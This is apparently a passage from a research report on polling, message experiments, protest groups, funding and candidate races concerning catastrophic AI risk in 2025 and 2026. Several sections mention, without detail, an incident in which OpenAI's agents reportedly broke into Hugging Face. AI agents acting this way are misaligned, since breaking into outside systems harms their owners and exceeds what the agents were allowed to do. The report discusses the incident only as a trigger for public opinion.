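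In The Argument's poll, expecting extinction from AI seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. Jain reported that 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and that 25 percent thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. About 2 percent of voters therefore did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen listed AI, and with figures this small, rounding could account for the difference. Such a weak effect is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a constituency by persuading more people that the danger is real.

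A 6 percent share is small, but the size of the share depends on how many issues people may choose. Navigator Research (2025), a progressive polling project, asks voters to choose up to five priorities for the president and Congress from a list. In December 2025 the list had 21 issues, the top one got 57 percent, and the average was about 22 percent. An issue on such a list could be a priority for a fifth of voters without being anyone's first choice. Lists also remind people of issues they might not have thought of. After the 2008 election, Pew asked voters what had mattered most to their choice for president. The economy was the answer of 58 percent of voters when pollsters read out a list, and of 35 percent when voters had to answer without one.

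Open questions, which give people no list of issues to choose from, are the hardest test for AI. Each December, AP-NORC uses one to ask which problems people want the government to work on in the coming year. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 71 percent mentioned at least one economic issue, 44 percent mentioned immigration and 41 percent mentioned health care. Twenty-two percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans mentioned the environment, which has had a mass movement for more than half a century. Even matching the Republican figure would be a very good result for AI campaigners.

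AI seems to be rising among the public's priorities. In a survey that Gizmodo covered in spring 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had grown more than that of any other issue over the previous year, and it had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. The worries behind that rise seem largely economic. Nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

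By October, AI had a modest place among voters' priorities for Congress. AP-NORC surveyed 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12 and asked which goals should be among the highest priorities for the next Congress. About four in ten registered voters included new laws regulating AI, according to La Nación's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Eighty percent included lowering the cost of living, 68 percent ending the war with Iran and 47 percent reducing the budget deficit, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities*. Respondents could choose as many goals as they liked, so the poll shows that many voters want an AI law, but not that they would choose a candidate because of it. The law they want may also be about chatbots and children, or about jobs.

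### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Americans had new reasons to think about losing control of AI. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a researcher quit Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and more oversight. By September 20, 69 percent of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed those calls.

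It seems to have changed opinion very little. The clearest evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who said AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point difference between two polls of that size can easily be chance. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

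Other comparisons are rougher because they involve different pollsters, but they show no surge either. In May, 71 percent told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, and in September AP-NORC's figure was 64 percent. Opposition to superintelligence also looks much as it did three years earlier. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58 percent opposed building it. In September 2023, 63 percent of voters said that regulation should actively prevent it, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

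AI could have become a higher priority for voters even if their opinions of it did not change, but the polls are much less clear about this. The Argument's 6 percent dates from before the incidents and AP-NORC's four in ten from after them, but the questions are too different to compare. Two ordinary polls of a thousand people each also could not reliably detect a rise from 6 to 8 percent in the share of voters with AI among their top two issues, even though that group would have grown by a third. The October polls came only weeks after the September warnings, so they can't show whether any new concern will last.

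Concern about AI has jumped once before and stayed high. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent when Pew first asked in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was 52 percent by August 2023 and still 50 percent two years later. The jump fits Weber's distinction between experience and description, since millions of people could try ChatGPT but could only read about the break-in at Hugging Face. The lasting concern counts somewhat against Downs, who would have expected interest to decline, although concern can stay high while people pay less attention.

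Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The incidents of 2026 are only a partial test of this idea, because the break-in at Hugging Face did not affect most voters' lives.

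## Experiments on messages about AI risk

A randomized message test can show whether hearing about the break-in at Hugging Face makes people more worried. A poll can't separate that effect from the possibility that the people who followed the story were more worried to begin with. In such a test, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message (or none, for a control group) and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group answers differently, the message is the likely reason.

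In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options whose features the researchers vary at random. From thousands of choices, the researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an option's chance of being chosen. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, asked people to choose between two proposals for regulating AI that differed in their purpose (safety or innovation), in who would write them (government or technology firms) and in whether they were national or international. A similar experiment with candidates instead of proposals could show whether voters would give up something else they want, such as a candidate from their own party, to get one who takes AI risk seriously.

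### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Some critics of AI safety argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

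The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point and the rest staying put. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

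The extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, they lowered the rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a borderline result. The third and largest experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So campaigners who talk about extinction probably do little to reduce readers' concern about bias or jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI that seems human, points out that extinction talk could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

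The experiments also help answer whether people rank extinction low only because they think it improbable, which the polls left open. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood and impact separately. People rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact. Few people can really believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than misinformation, so they may have given high ratings to everything or found extinction too unreal to rate.

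None of this shows that warnings about catastrophe change votes or lead to action. Hoes and Gilardi's outcomes included supporting and signing a petition on responsible AI, but the article's main text reports no results for either.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

When researchers compare several AI harms, extinction tends to come last. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

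Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar result in the United States in October 2025, using maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last. Inequality was the closest theme to the power of technology companies, so the test provides little evidence about how a message on corporate power would do.

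The method has no control group, so it shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them changes anyone's mind. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Even a popular theme may not lead people to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

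The weapons theme did better than existential risk, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the ranking is less discouraging for catastrophic risk in general than for extinction. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes another test, which compared several stories about AI. The most compelling story had an identifiable victim, killed or hurt by a nerve agent that AI had designed, even though that story was invented and the others came from news reports. Both results suggest that people respond better to a danger they can picture than to the idea of losing control.

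The break-in at Hugging Face also gave campaigners an example of losing control of AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August, in which people gave moment-by-moment reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script instead described the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard about, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures.

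This is a promising lead, but not strong evidence. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between them, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber. Engagious also found in the first round that people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is right, a better story about catastrophe may add little to support for the rules, though it could still make people care more about them.

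### What people say and what they do

The experiments above measured opinions or intentions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also recorded what people did. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a fictitious political statement about AI, automation and the economy that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. None of the statements was about extinction.

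The pessimistic statement, which warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent in the control group. The optimistic statement lowered the share by 2.6 points. People could also choose a petition to support and, at the end of the survey, follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. An optimistic or balanced statement lowered the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that political messages about AI change which policies people want but make them less likely to mobilize.

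About one in fourteen of the people who said they would sign did so, though signing an online petition is one of the easiest political acts. This is a reason to discount the Social Change Lab's and Seismic's results, which rest on what people said would move them. The gap between intention and action might be smaller or larger for messages about catastrophe.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success in getting people to act. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults each chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade the treatment groups to sign a real petition, and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with the control group. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive chats raised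 the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also led people to give the petition's sponsor an average of 8 pence more out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

Attitudes moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect. The conversations that changed attitudes most also did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

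Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did. If AI risk works the same way, campaigners may gain more by asking the many people who already worry to do something specific than by trying to frighten the rest. A group that picks its messages by how much they raise concern could then be picking the wrong ones.

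None of the petitions was about catastrophic AI risk. The closest was a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament petition about the risk of nuclear war, used in the first experiment. The participants were paid for their attention, and campaigners rarely get seven minutes of a stranger's time. Signing a petition once is also far easier than paying dues for years.

### Fading effects, opposing messages and missing failures

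The Battiston and Hackenburg studies both measured action in the same session as the message, so their results can't show how long the effects last. The effects of other political persuasion often fade quickly. In 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized when and where a Texas governor's television ads would run. The ads increased his support, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Voters could easily forget a single article about superintelligence that they read months before an election.

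Voters will also hear optimistic messages about AI. Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of hearing both sides, because its balanced statement combined the hopes and fears from the other two. That statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic statement alone. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and focus group participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy. But a campaign with Leading the Future's budget might be more persuasive, since it could test its own ads and run only the best.

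Tests by advocates need particular care because a group may publish only the messages that appear to work. If it tests twenty useless messages using the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, on average one will appear to work. Researchers can guard against this by registering their hypotheses in advance, as Hoes and Gilardi did, and reporting every result.

Some tests would look successful almost regardless of the message. In a pilot by the advocate Noah Wilson, people spent an average of about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. But people are poor judges of how much they have changed, and many will guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Comparing answers before and after is better, but it doesn't help much if the audience chose to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*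 (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It cites a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. Much of the difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

### The experiment that would answer the question

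There are few good experiments on how to mobilize people over AI, and the Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, says there is "virtually no empirical research" on it. Experiments on how AI affects which candidate people choose are even rarer. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Borwein and others, which found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. That study concerns jobs, and conjoint experiments that set a candidate's position on catastrophic risk against other positions are very rare, if any have been published.

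A useful message test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, child safety, corporate power or something unrelated. Some people in each group would also see an industry reply. Everyone could then sign a petition, donate part of a bonus or write to a legislator, and the researchers would contact them again after a week, three months and a year. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) offers a model from climate politics. A megastudy tests many messages or techniques in a single experiment, which makes the results easier to compare.

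The experiment would have to be large. If 3 percent of people sign without a message and a good message raises that to 4 percent, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would take more than 26,000 people, before adding the industry replies. The Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted for about 1,600 people in eight groups, or 200 in each, of whom about six would sign at a 3 percent rate.

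The conjoint experiment would ask people to choose between pairs of candidates, described by party and by their positions on prices, abortion and AI. The AI positions would have to be specific, such as banning superintelligence, protecting children from chatbots or leaving the industry alone. Otherwise the result would mix concern about catastrophic risk with everything else people dislike about AI. Each person would make many choices, so that researchers could look for an issue public, a group of people who care strongly about the issue. If an AI position raised a candidate's support by three points on average, that could mean that nearly everyone cares a little or that a few people care enough to abandon their party. Only people who care that much would be likely to become a lasting constituency.

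A conjoint would probably still exaggerate the effect, because it shows people each candidate's AI position, which they might never hear of during a campaign. A field experiment in a real primary would avoid that problem. A campaign could choose half the precincts at random and mail voters there a letter about its candidate's position on superintelligence, and mail voters in the other precincts a letter about something else. The official results would show whether the first letter won more votes.

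## Members, donors and protesters: the organizations' own numbers

Outside experiments, the best evidence that people will act on AI risk is how many join a group, donate to it and turn up when it asks. The groups' own figures are hard to compare because each group counts different things, and some figures are old. On a web page in June 2026, PauseAI claimed more than 2,000 members on Discord, a chat platform, and more than 100 volunteers. The page had the same numbers in November 2024, so probably nobody had updated them, although it's also possible that the organization hadn't grown in a year and a half.

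Appeals for money tend to be more informative. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's review of its work, reports the branch's costs and income. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, projected its budget in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for 2026 funds. The membership figure for Pull the Plug comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a copy of a Guardian report from early October 2026. The largest sum below comes from the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. The other figures are PauseAI's own.

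| Organization | Date | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (international) | November 2024 | Discord members | More than 2,000 |
| PauseAI (international) | November 2024 | Volunteers | More than 100 |
| PauseAI (international) | Mid-2026 | Total budget since 2023 | Under $600,000 |
| PauseAI France | Mid-2026 | Paying members | More than 100 |
| PauseAI UK | Mid-2026 | Yearly costs | About £100,000 |
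| PauseAI UK | Mid-2026 | Recent gifts from individuals | About £5,000 |
| PauseAI US | Appeal for 2026 | Projected yearly budget | $440,000 |
| Pull the Plug | October 2026 | Members | About 300 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Contributions received | $45.2 million |

Only the French figure is clearly a count of paying members. The membership test requires hundreds of thousands of members who renew every year, and the French figure is about a thousandth of that.

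### From a signature to a weekly commitment

Organizers often think of participation as a ladder, asking people for something easy first and then for something harder. Signing an online statement takes a few seconds. Sending a message to a legislator takes a minute or two if a website drafts it and finds the address, and it shows the legislator's office that a voter cares about the subject. A march takes most of a day. Members pay dues every year, so they have to keep deciding that the group is worth the money. Regular volunteering is the most demanding step, and *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* seeks people who will work five to ten unpaid hours a week.

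British figures allow a rough comparison between support in polls and active participation. In the January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 percent of adults, or about 33 million people, supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 people across several countries, so 200,000 is a generous estimate of its British subscribers. About 300 people joined the London march in February 2026. PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 marchers came with PauseAI UK, the group that wants a pause.

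| Step | People | Supporters of a ban for each person who got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban in a poll | 33 million | 1 |
| Join ControlAI's mailing list | 200,000 at most generous | 165 |
| March in London | 300 | 110,000 |
| March with PauseAI | 150 | 220,000 |

The people in one row are not all in the row above, and many supporters of a ban had probably never heard of the march. Still, the drop from the list to the march is about 670 to one, much steeper than the drop from the poll to the list. Messages to legislators belong between the list and the march. PauseAI began counting them only in 2026, when a campaign by twelve of its chapters produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. There were fewer participants than emails, since one person can email several representatives.

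In 2024, PauseAI had about one volunteer for every 20 people on its Discord server. Its British branch hopes to have 10,000 highly dedicated volunteers one day. At the 2024 rate, that would require 200,000 people on Discord, a hundred times as many as PauseAI had worldwide that year. Better training and local groups could raise the share who volunteer, and PauseAI is trying both.

### Protest sizes

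Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people at the San Francisco march on July 11, 2026, while Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported over 200. For the March event, Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported nearly 200, at the upper end of Transformer's range. Michaël Trazzi, the organizer, called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

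Reporters also gave different counts for the September protest. Torrez reported about two dozen people at the morning rally, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) described dozens marching to City Hall to ask for a local AI state of emergency. In October, a new coalition called Irreplaceable held a national walkout, which KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered in San Francisco.

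| Date | Place | Organizer | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to spring 2025 | Britain | PauseAI UK | Fewer than 50 at the largest | *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Futurism |
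| July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 to 400 | Hindustan Times, Financial Express |
| September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Two dozen or more | Torrez, Africanews |
| October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
| November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

Turnout clearly rose between 2025 and early 2026. It is much harder to see a trend after that.

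PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. That estimate is based on a handful of events, and the biggest was a joint march with another group. On that trend, the November march would have drawn about 730 people, but the reported turnout of "hundreds" is too vague to show whether it did. If the trend continued, a march would draw a million people at the end of 2032. The branch describes a march of that size as one way it could win a pause, though it expects a serious AI accident to bring out that many people sooner. A reader who commented on *One year of PauseAI UK* calculated that reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers would take about six years at the same pace, and many of the group's supporters think superintelligence could arrive well before then.

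### Why so few people come

Organizers give different explanations. Elmore said in an interview quoted by Transformer that the people the issue attracts "tend to not like protesting." Trazzi thinks a one-day protest puts too little pressure on a company. After a small PauseAI event frustrated him, he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, told Transformer that people already dislike superintelligence and need persuading that they can make a difference. His explanation is consistent with people expressing alarm in polls but not acting on it.

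Alex McCoy thinks talk of extinction among rich San Francisco technologists is the wrong message because it won't bring hundreds of people into the street, but concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers might.

The October walkout was a partial test of McCoy's idea. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had founded Irreplaceable in August. The coalition demanded a freeze on AI development, a public say in how AI is used, and a public share of its economic benefits. People walked out in about 50 cities and on campuses. If each site drew two dozen people, as San Francisco did, about 1,200 took part. That would be more than at any march in the table, but few for a national coalition. Holding the walkout on a Tuesday may have reduced turnout, and some of the other sites may have been much larger than San Francisco's.

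The walkout is even weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Students at Florida A&M University were worried about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, one Colorado organizer complained that classmates use AI for homework and tests, and another wanted a statewide moratorium with limits on data centers. McCoy may be right that these subjects bring out more people, but marching against cheating doesn't show that someone will vote on superintelligence.

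*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by researchers at the Social Change Lab, lists five things that movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. It found that AI was short of nearly all of them, and that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. The later break-in at Hugging Face is a possible trigger, but nobody died in it, unlike in the article's examples, the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd.

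### Who pays

PauseAI's international body paid all of its British branch's costs, including staff, but could do so only until the end of June 2026. It was turning its national branches into separate legal entities that would raise their own money. Weeks before the deadline, the British branch reported about £5,000 in new donations from individuals, enough to run it for less than three weeks. It was still organizing marches in November.

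About 1,700 people giving £5 a month would cover the costs of PauseAI's British branch, and about 3,700 giving $10 a month would cover the budget of PauseAI US. Either group could then claim that ordinary supporters fund it, but it would still be far too small to be a mass constituency.

Pull the Plug has 300 members, but its organizers told the Guardian that it is funded by an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. Several other campaigns against the AI race also get money from technology insiders. PauseAI's international body has been poorer. It had about €90,000 in the bank in November 2024, and in mid-2026 its leaders warned that it would run out of money that October.

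The Future of Life Institute received about 75 times as much money in 2025 as PauseAI's international body had to spend in more than three years. Total contributions don't show how many people gave, but much of the institute's wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, valued at about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Humans First also depended on a single source at the beginning, a loan from the Center for AI Safety.

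Even gifts from individuals can come from a narrow group. Elmore published her appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible, many of whom already work on AI safety. In *AMA*, an earlier post there, she sought money for salaries of $260,000 a year. A thousand small gifts from that forum would help PauseAI US stay independent of any one donor, but would be little evidence of support among the general public.

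The groups may still be right about what people want. PauseAI US can cite polls to support its claim that most Americans favor a pause. But the people who answered those polls didn't choose PauseAI US to speak for them, and they can't withdraw support from a group they never joined. A large donor can withdraw support, and so has more influence over the group than the public does. A legislator who wants to know how voters feel would learn more from fifty letters from constituents than from a group's budget.

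New organizations often need a few large gifts before they can recruit anyone, so relying on large donors in the first year or two is a weak reason to dismiss them. The reason is stronger if members' money still covers only a small part of the costs years later. PauseAI is in its fourth year. Its French branch, which employs its own staff and has paying members, is the best sign that a chapter can support itself.

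### Growth and splits

In summer 2026, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Formosa Deportiva. In the week that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, warned about extinction, 681 people signed up. If they became volunteers at the same rate as PauseAI's Discord members did in 2024, about 34 would stay active. The real number may well be higher, because people who ask to volunteer are probably keener than people who join a chat server.

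Street protests did not grow the way sign-ups did. The September march in San Francisco came after both events and was smaller than the ones in March and July. London's marches in February and November each drew hundreds of people. Signing up takes a few minutes at home, so a frightening week can raise sign-ups without raising turnout. The sign-up figures end in early October, too soon to show whether the new volunteers stayed or whether the midterm elections brought in more.

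Opposition to data centers grew faster in at least one place. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity best known for defending green belt land, grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centers in Scotland. The list is now about twice the size of PauseAI's published worldwide Discord membership, though Scotland has only 5.5 million people. This fits what Olson's theory predicts about people who live near data centers.

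The groups that do focus on catastrophe have also split over illegal protest. PauseAI bans it. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to do it anyway, founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them there in February 2025. That September, Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) recounts that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strike, but the company did not respond.

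In November 2025, Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague, and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered the episode five months later, after an attack on Sam Altman's home. PauseAI US runs independently of the other PauseAI branches and works with them only informally.

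Splits matter more in a movement this small because a few departures can remove much of a group's experience, but splits don't always end cooperation. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized the February march together, even though Pull the Plug disrupts industry events and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive."

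## Candidates and super PACs that campaigned for AI safety

People who would never march or join a group may still vote, so a candidate could find support for AI safety that organizers have missed. A few candidates have campaigned on it, but outside groups spent huge sums for or against most of them, which makes it hard to tell how many votes their message won.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

An early attempt to win votes through concern about future catastrophes focused on pandemics rather than AI. In 2022, Carrick Flynn ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district, promising to help prevent another pandemic like Covid-19. Flynn, a political newcomer, said he had advised the federal government on technology and disaster preparedness (OPB, 2022). Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $11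 million to help him.

Flynn lost badly to Andrea Salinas, a state representative who led 41 percent to 19 in early returns, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). A week later, Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put total spending on his behalf at $14 million, or $1,217 for each vote he received, compared with $101 per vote for Salinas.

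His weaknesses as a candidate explain much of this. He never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and he angered environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. Most voters knew him only from television ads. A rival made the money an issue, accusing Flynn and Bankman-Fried of illegal coordination, which Flynn's spokesman denied (Michigan Public, 2022). By one count of federal records, Flynn's campaign received fewer than ten contributions from Oregonians outside his family, while Salinas received more than 750.

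Flynn's defeat fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters don't reward preparation, even though these voters had just lived through two years of Covid. But a stronger candidate with the same message might have done much better. The race is clearer evidence about the limits of campaign spending, because $11 million in ads made Flynn well known without giving him local allies or donors.

### Alex Bores in New York

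Four years later, AI itself became a leading issue in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, the Manhattan House seat from which Jerry Nadler was retiring. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and computer engineer who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents.

Bores wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for the most advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. He also wanted the government to have contingency plans, possibly including a kill switch in case development turned catastrophic. In April 2026 he added a proposal to tax AI use and shares in leading AI companies to fund direct payments that would make up for lost jobs.

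Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, had made Bores its first target the previous November. In its ads, it attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for the people who supported him, rather than arguing against AI safety. One of those supporters was Bankman-Fried, by then a convicted fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in his first Assembly race in 2022, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. In one ad, the network asked whether this was really who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids." The industry's ad makers apparently assumed that voters liked AI safety.

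The attack brought in much larger sums on the other side. Transformer's figures for the main outside spenders are below.

| Spender | Position | Amount | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million | Technology investors and executives |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | More than $13 million | The Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
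| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to AI safety |
| Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | His own fortune |

The three groups supporting Bores together spent more than $19 million, and employees of AI companies gave his campaign over $450,000. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Larsen was also an investor in Anthropic.

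On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, 39 percent to 35 percent with most votes counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Bores gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him. On Kalshi, a prediction market, traders gave him a 10 percent chance of winning when the group entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. Lasher's chances also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, as the other candidates' chances fell. If we ignore the other candidates, Bores's chance of beating Lasher rose from about 14 percent to 31 percent. In the polls, he was nine points behind in April, but every May poll put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

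Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks the industry's attacks on Bores caused his rise. He said that Bores had been polling in single digits and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He may be right, but he favors AI safety rules and would like the industry to believe that attacking candidates backfires. Unknown candidates also tend to gain as voters learn their names, and the $19 million spent in support of Bores would have helped voters learn his.

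### Why one race can't isolate the AI message

Both leading candidates favored AI regulation, though only Bores made AI central to his campaign. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centers and wanted to limit the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. A voter who cared most about AI could reasonably have chosen either candidate. In his victory speech, Lasher also rejected the AI companies' involvement and promised not to take his cues from either side.

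He had also worked for Nadler and Bloomberg, who both endorsed him, as did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). Governor Kathy Hochul, another former employer, endorsed him too. Bores had to compete with him and with several other candidates who had their own followings.

We can't tell from the result whether the AI message helped or hurt Bores, because we don't know how he would have done without it. If he would have won 25 percent on his record and personality alone, the message and the fight around it gained him ten points. If he would have won 40 percent, they lost him five points and probably the seat.

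Bores talked about lost jobs as well as catastrophe, and in his concession speech he attacked "a handful of oligarchs" who opposed any regulation of their industry. Some people probably voted for him because they wanted an AI kill switch, and others because they disliked billionaires.

Transformer concluded that AI is not yet a winning issue but that opposing the industry may not be catastrophic for a candidate. The race supports the second claim better than the first, since Bores came close to winning despite $8 million in attacks. But he had more than twice that much money on his side, so candidates without rich allies can't count on doing as well.

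### The two networks

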